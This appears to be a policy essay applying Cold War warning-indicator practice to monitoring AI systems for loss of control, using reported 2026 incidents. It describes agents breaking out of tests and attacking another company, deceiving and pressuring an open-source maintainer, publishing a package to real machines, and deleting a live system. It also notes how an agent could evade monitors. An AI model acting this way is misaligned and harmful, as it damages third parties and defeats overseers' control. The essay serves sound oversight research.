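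The break-in was real, so it was a true alarm about OpenAI's containment. It is weaker evidence that models want to escape human control, because these agents were trying to get a high test score. In later tests, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but much less so about the internal tests where developers try their newest models.

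The events before the break-in partly support Yudkowsky and Soares. Cheating on tasks is familiar behaviour for AI systems, and OpenAI's account includes a decade-old example of a boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Staff who saw odd messages in May may have taken them for another known nuisance. But OpenAI's account supports poor communication at least as strongly as an explanation. The people who saw the early signs apparently did not decide whether to resume the evaluations, much as American reports of concern about Korea in 1950 probably never reached policy makers.

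The response was more than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. The most severe alerts now act as a tripwire, because staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

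Outsiders also pressed for more information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president dodged journalists' questions in July, though the company then promised a technical report and published it in August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR called for independent investigations of what caused such incidents, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

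The retroactive argument is stronger here than it is for laboratory deception. A developer in 2020 would very probably have agreed to stop if its models broke out of a test and attacked another company. OpenAI did stop some of its work in response, but it set the terms of the pause itself. By 26 August it was already resuming some research, although the METR investigation had not covered the planned fixes. In September another agent escaped from its test environment and OpenAI paused again, so the first round of fixes was evidently incomplete.

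### Whether missed alarms are the larger danger

In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to OceanGate, the company that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with sensors to detect hull damage. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company recognised an emergency. The submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. AI developers also take measurements without a theory that would tell them which readings are dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first fatal mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it, whereas the British participants who became more careful after missed alarms could do so only because they had another round.

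People also seem to forgive false alarms more readily when the danger is grave. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* cites the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano. No major eruption followed, but observers later judged the evacuation justified. Failures to warn of eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand brought lasting criticism.

The main objection is that false alarms can lead people to ignore real ones. A warning protects people only if the system detects the danger and they respond, so the share of dangers they respond to is the detection rate multiplied by the response rate. The next table uses invented figures to compare a strict system with a more sensitive one.

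| System | Real dangers detected | Warnings people act on | Real dangers people act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Sensitive, little loss of trust | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Sensitive, moderate loss of trust | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Sensitive, severe loss of trust | 90% | 40% | 36% |

The sensitive system is better unless the response rate falls below 60%. If the estimate by Trainor and colleagues applied here, raising the false-alarm ratio by 30 percentage points would lower the response rate only from 90% to about 83%. But Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

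For a developer watching its own models, missed alarms are probably a larger danger than false ones, as long as the first response is small. If OpenAI had paused the training runs in late May to find out why isolated agents were exchanging messages, it would have lost some research time. It instead began the July evaluations without understanding the problem, and its agents attacked another company. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, and it gives no figure for how often they flag harmless behaviour. Staff who receive dozens of false alerts a week might start dismissing them well before the 30 minutes are up.

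The same conclusion does not hold for a government watching a rival, because it could respond to a false alarm with sabotage or a missile strike. It also has to watch for false alarms on the rival's side. American analysts may have missed these when they dismissed Soviet fears in 1984.

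## How to build a checklist that can also lower the alarm

Grabo thought an indicator list was not much use in quiet times, "unless one needs to be reassured periodically that things are pretty normal." Soviet leaders in the early 1980s badly needed that reassurance, and RYaN was poorly designed to give it. Some of the people who ran the programme could see why, and in 1984 and 1986 they discussed several corrections that would improve almost any warning list.

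### What the KGB and the Stasi tried to correct

According to Wolf, Lev Shapkin of the KGB told the East Germans in August 1984 that a list should try to include only signs indispensable to a surprise nuclear attack. Wolf's service then agreed to revise its own catalogue for priorities, clarity and length. The Stasi made further proposals in its April 1986 report.

| Correction | What had happened by April 1986 |
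|---|---|
| Keep only signs an attack could not do without | Not carried out: the East German catalogue had 292 entries, and its managers were adding dozens more |
| Record the normal situation first | Partly carried out: a situation room kept continuous watch, but many entries still had no normal figure attached |
| Pick out key indicators | Still a plan for that year |
| Withhold the full list from collectors | Carried out for the KGB's selected residents, who received tasks drawn from the list |

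The first correction would have changed the most and was the hardest to make. As Shapkin knew, an attacker could skip most of the preparations in the catalogue. The only unavoidable steps were the decision and the order to launch, which the KGB had little hope of seeing, so a list that followed his rule strictly might have been almost empty. A workable version would also keep signs that are very rare in peacetime, such as crews distributing nuclear weapons, even though their absence would not be reassuring. Bureaucratic incentives were probably an obstacle too, because an officer could be blamed for deleting an entry that later mattered but lost nothing by adding a useless one.

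Recording the normal situation takes months of tedious counting, time that analysts could spend looking for war plans, but Grabo thought it worthwhile. She thought a file kept only for abnormalities would become a "white elephant". She advised analysts to file background material too, such as how a country mobilises, because they would need it to judge an abnormal event when one came.

The KGB withheld its list partly to avoid boilerplate, and the Stasi went further and told its units to use agents largely without revealing the real purpose. This stops collectors from copying the list's wording into their reports, but RYaN still produced stock replies because officers had to report on schedule and could guess what Moscow wanted. A collector who doesn't know why a sign matters may also overlook a similar one. American practice suggests a better compromise. Grabo found that military attachés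 who had the full list kept it in the safe and rarely used it, because it was too general for any one place. She preferred specific questions about specific cities. A neutral question, such as how many offices were lit on Tuesday and why, also allows for an ordinary explanation.

### Signs that count against the danger

Grabo advised analysts in a crisis to distinguish between signs that have appeared, signs that have definitely not appeared, and signs that nobody has been able to check. If a checklist only marks the signs that have appeared, readers can't tell which of the others are absent and which are unchecked.

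The Stasi, for example, should have marked the 66 indicators it did not cover as "unknown" every month, because a blank was not evidence of peace. But if a good source had reported that American bomber crews were going home for Christmas, the Stasi should have included that in its report to Moscow as evidence of peace.

Confirming that something has not happened can take as much work as confirming that it has. An enemy planning a surprise attack will also try to supply reassuring signs, so analysts should give most weight to signs that would hamper an attacker. For example, a government can easily make a friendly speech just before going to war, but sending its missile crews on leave would make its own attack harder.

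The loss-of-control framework by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues provides no clear way to lower the alarm level. Its level 1 applies when indications have appeared "exclusively" in research or controlled tests, with no time limit. Read literally, a single incident in real use rules out level 1 forever, however well later systems behave. A time window would solve this by letting the level fall after, say, twelve months without a confirmed incident, provided that developers had kept up a stated amount of monitoring. Without that condition, a developer could lower the level by monitoring less.

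### Grouping signs that share a cause

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) used the same framework to rate three sets of incidents from that summer as level 2: the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, three cases in which Claude reached other organisations' live systems, and misbehaviour by both companies' models in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute.

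In all the incidents, someone had disabled some of the safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. To that extent, they are a single finding about how organisations ran cybersecurity tests in 2026. But the Institute also asks whether both companies' models had crossed the same capability threshold, which would make the cluster more worrying. Grouping the incidents leaves that question open, but it stops an analyst from counting them as three independent warnings before anyone has answered it.

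In the most serious British case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who saw through the attempt and refused. The Institute matched this case to three indicators, namely unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Under the framework, three indicators in a single case are a criterion for level 4, yet the rating stayed at 2. The lower rating is reasonable, since all three matches came from one plan and the British testers found no resulting harm. A rule that counted separate causes would have given the same rating without anyone having to overlook the written criteria.

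Grouping too many signs together can hide a real second warning. Analysts should write down why they think two signs share a cause, and separate them again if that reason turns out to be wrong.

### Scoring items and retiring them

The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 showed American analysts how the Warsaw Pact mobilised, and they refined their Soviet lists afterwards. Grabo rightly considered crises that ended in military action the most useful kind, because when a crisis fades without it, nobody can be sure which developments were preparations. The record also needs to include quiet months and crises that came to nothing, because a list tuned only to invasions will keep every item that appeared before one, including items that appear every autumn.

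Analysts can score their own judgement too. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. For September 1969, when no Soviet attack on China came, the CIA analyst who had said 85% would score 0.72 and those who had said 20% would score 0.04. One result is weak evidence of skill, so analysts would have to make many forecasts about smaller events, such as whether a country will call up reservists by a certain date. Skill at forecasting those events may not carry over to forecasting a surprise attack.

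Unlike the KGB, AI developers can create the danger on purpose and test whether the checklist detects it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively and found that the deception survived later safety training. A developer could mix such models with ordinary ones and measure how often each checklist item flags each kind, which would give a likelihood ratio based on data instead of opinion. This would be a first estimate, because planted deception may be easier to detect than deception that develops by itself.

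Items also need an end date. American list-makers dropped some preparations that were so long-term that their connection with any particular war was doubtful. The Stasi proposed adding to its list every year but did not propose annual deletions. If every item expires after a year unless someone gives a reason to renew it, the list no longer grows by default. Officials may let an item lapse because it has not matched recently, but even a good sign of a rare event will seldom match. They should instead ask whether a match would still change their estimate. For AI, the answer can change with each generation of models, so six months may be a better limit.

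### Who collects and who judges

The KGB assigned some of this work to separate evaluation units, which were to assess raw reports and remove anything that could identify the source before passing them to the new RYaN division. This protected agents but made it harder for the division to notice when two reports came from the same person. Giving each source a code number would have protected agents while letting the division see which reports shared a source.

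Grabo had worked in a separate warning office. Its analysts could work on warning full time, combine evidence from different regions and remember earlier crises. But the office had no senior official to argue for it and no communications of its own, so even in an emergency it had to send questions to the field through another agency. Larger agencies reviewed its papers, often after committing themselves to a different view. Grabo suggested rotating most of the staff and keeping a few for long periods.

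In an AI company, the equivalent would be to have test results judged by people who did not design the test and do not depend on the product's release. They would need the authority to stop work, as well as direct contact with the people who read the logs. Without that contact, separation can keep a warning from being acted on. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' messages in May 2026, but this had no effect on the July tests.

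*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) recommends giving decision-makers an official devil's advocate who makes them prepare for events that seem improbable. This helps prevent missed alarms, but an organisation that already expects the worst, as the KGB did, needs someone to argue that nothing unusual is happening.

### One indicator rewritten

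In the loss-of-control framework, the signs of unauthorised resource acquisition include unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission. Both an agent that asks its operator for access to a folder and one that breaks into another company could match. The next table gives a narrower version. Its baseline comes from a real review, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Rewritten indicator |
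|---|---|
| Observation | During a test or internal task, an agent uses an account, password, payment or computer that its operators did not provide, in order to act on a system outside a written list of permitted ones |
| Baseline | About 4 affected runs per 100,000 |
| Innocent causes to check | Testers left internet access on by mistake; the prompt wrongly described the system as simulated; a person gave permission; another program made the connection |
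| What would cancel it | Investigators find that a person gave permission or another program was responsible; or they correct the set-up and the agent stays within its limits in 3,000 reruns of the task |
| Response to any match | Software stops the run, saves the logs and alerts a named person |
| Response if nothing has cancelled it after one day | The developer cuts internet access for that model's tests and tells anyone affected |
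| Response if it recurs after the correction | The developer stops using the model with internet tools and brings in outside investigators |
| Expiry | Six months, or the next generation of models |

The baseline comes from Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, affecting six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's live systems. The figure is rough because all six runs involved the test environment of one outside partner, so they share a cause, and because a search for less serious cases would have found more. If the agent behaves well in 3,000 reruns, the developer can be about 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. But the reruns must look like the original task, or the model may recognise them as a test.

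One of Anthropic's cases shows how the indicator would work. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to solve a security puzzle and found instructions to install a software package that did not exist. It registered an account and published a package of its own, which ran on fifteen real computers in about an hour. The prompt had said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "not okay", then decided the environment was staged and went ahead.

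The Institute for Security and Technology calls this a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition. It would also match the rewritten indicator, and the run would stop at once. But the false prompt partly excuses the model, and only the reruns would show what it does with a true one. If it respected the limits in every rerun, the match would no longer count as a warning about loss of control. The incident would still be a security failure, and the owners of the fifteen computers would still need to be told.

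### Small steps at low confidence

The first response in the table is one a developer can undo the next day. Stopping a test run loses only a little computing time, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify it, and the developer can use the saved logs to decide whether to do more. A step that is hard to reverse, such as abandoning a model, requires much stronger evidence and a decision by a person.

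The first step should be automatic, because agents work quickly. According to the Institute, the agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. A committee that meets weekly would have met at most once during that time.

A company can use small responses to avoid large ones. It could stop a hundred suspicious runs and restart each one without ever asking why they kept happening. So the checklist has to state in advance which evidence requires the next step and which allows a return to the previous one. Langan Riekhof and Lin also want officials to write and rehearse their plans before a surprise comes. Rehearsal takes senior people's time, but it can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to disconnect a system.

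Between rivals, a step must also look small to the other side. Moving researchers to a guarded site would not look small, even if it were easy to reverse.

### Telling the rival

A government can prevent some false alarms by announcing harmless activities that a rival might otherwise count as warning signs. The United States and the Soviet Union slowly built up arrangements for doing this.

| Year | Arrangement |
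|---|---|
| 1963 | A direct teletype line between Washington and Moscow |
| 1971 | A promise to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon |
| 1975 | The Helsinki Final Act, under which European and North American states were to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead |
| 1986 | The Stockholm Document, which lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and allowed inspections that the host could not refuse |
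| 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles |

The Helsinki rule did not cover Able Archer 83, because few troops moved. A threshold based on what is easy to count can leave out what the other side fears most. Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alert went to President Yeltsin. Nobody can count the alarms that these arrangements prevented, so the main argument for them is that they require little of the countries involved.

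The United States and China began a similar arrangement for AI in September 2026. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, despite American accusations of AI theft. During President Xi's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

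The two sides even use different terms for the incidents the channel covers. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "SI incidents", where SI is short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version uses "AI incidents". The two probably mean the same thing, but an official who took the American term literally might wait for something far more dramatic before calling. The rules for using the channel are also unclear. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

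The channel would be most useful if one country's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a company in the other. The victim's government would have to decide within hours whether the attack was accidental or deliberate, and a prompt call with technical evidence could help. It would also help to give notice of planned events that might look like a takeoff or an attack, including security upgrades, long pauses in releases and government exercises. Even without an agreement, each side could start by following Grabo's advice to record its own actions in the same chronology as the enemy's. An analyst could then see, for example, that a rival's sudden secrecy had begun two days after an American announcement.

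However, a notice can be a lie, and a government that believes it too readily may miss a real danger. The Stockholm Document dealt with this through inspections. Inspectors could count tanks in a field without learning how to build one, but an inspector who checked what a data centre was computing might learn the secrets that made it valuable. AI inspections will therefore be harder to agree on. For now, the two countries have a dialogue and a promised channel. They can use these to explain an event, but not to verify the explanation.

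### New dangers, gamed lists and access

A strict list can miss whatever its writers failed to imagine. Grabo conceded that every crisis brought developments that no list had anticipated. The rewritten indicator has this weakness too. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. If the agent used only the access it had been given, the indicator would not match, even though this is one way people could gradually lose control.

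It is best to keep two records. A short list of tested items can raise the alarm, and an open notebook of oddities can only prompt someone to investigate. Grabo's chronology was a notebook of this kind. She admitted that not every anomaly led to a crisis, but thought that "all crises are made up of anomalies". Langan Riekhof and Lin likewise recommend scanning widely outside one's own field. They point out that DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American officials but not most AI researchers, who had seen the published work. Regular conversations with those researchers would have helped the officials more than a longer list of chip purchases. The notebook takes time to read, and a danger that develops within days may never move from it to the list.

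Publishing a checklist makes it easier to game. Bollinger and colleagues rate activity at an inhuman pace as a low-value sign because it is easy to mimic. An agent could hide it just as easily by waiting between actions. But keeping everything secret would prevent outsiders from noticing a bad test or a threshold set to suit the developer. A developer could instead publish the kinds of behaviour it looks for, the scoring rule and the planned responses, while an outside body keeps the exact test tasks secret. When a task was retired, that body could publish it with the results, so that critics could check old tests without helping anyone pass new ones. The drawback is a delay of some months before anyone can spot a mistake.

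Access is the hardest problem. METR's reviewers saw much at Anthropic because the company let them, and it controlled what they could publish. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists, looked for warning signs that outsiders can observe without a company's permission. They considered conversations that users post online among the most practical and valuable of these. They also considered unexpected connections between systems highly valuable, but hard to monitor unless a regulator can demand the data. They concede that open sources cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case.

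Independent monitors can therefore check some parts of a developer's account, but they cannot replace what insiders can see. Bollinger and colleagues want long-term funding from outside the industry and agreements under which cloud companies share data. Both would help, though access would still depend on a company's permission if the company could end the agreement. The British tests were stronger in this respect because a public body ran them and published what it found. A legal right of entry, like the one in the Stockholm Document, would go further, but it would increase the risk of leaks, and inspectors would need enough expertise to understand what they saw.
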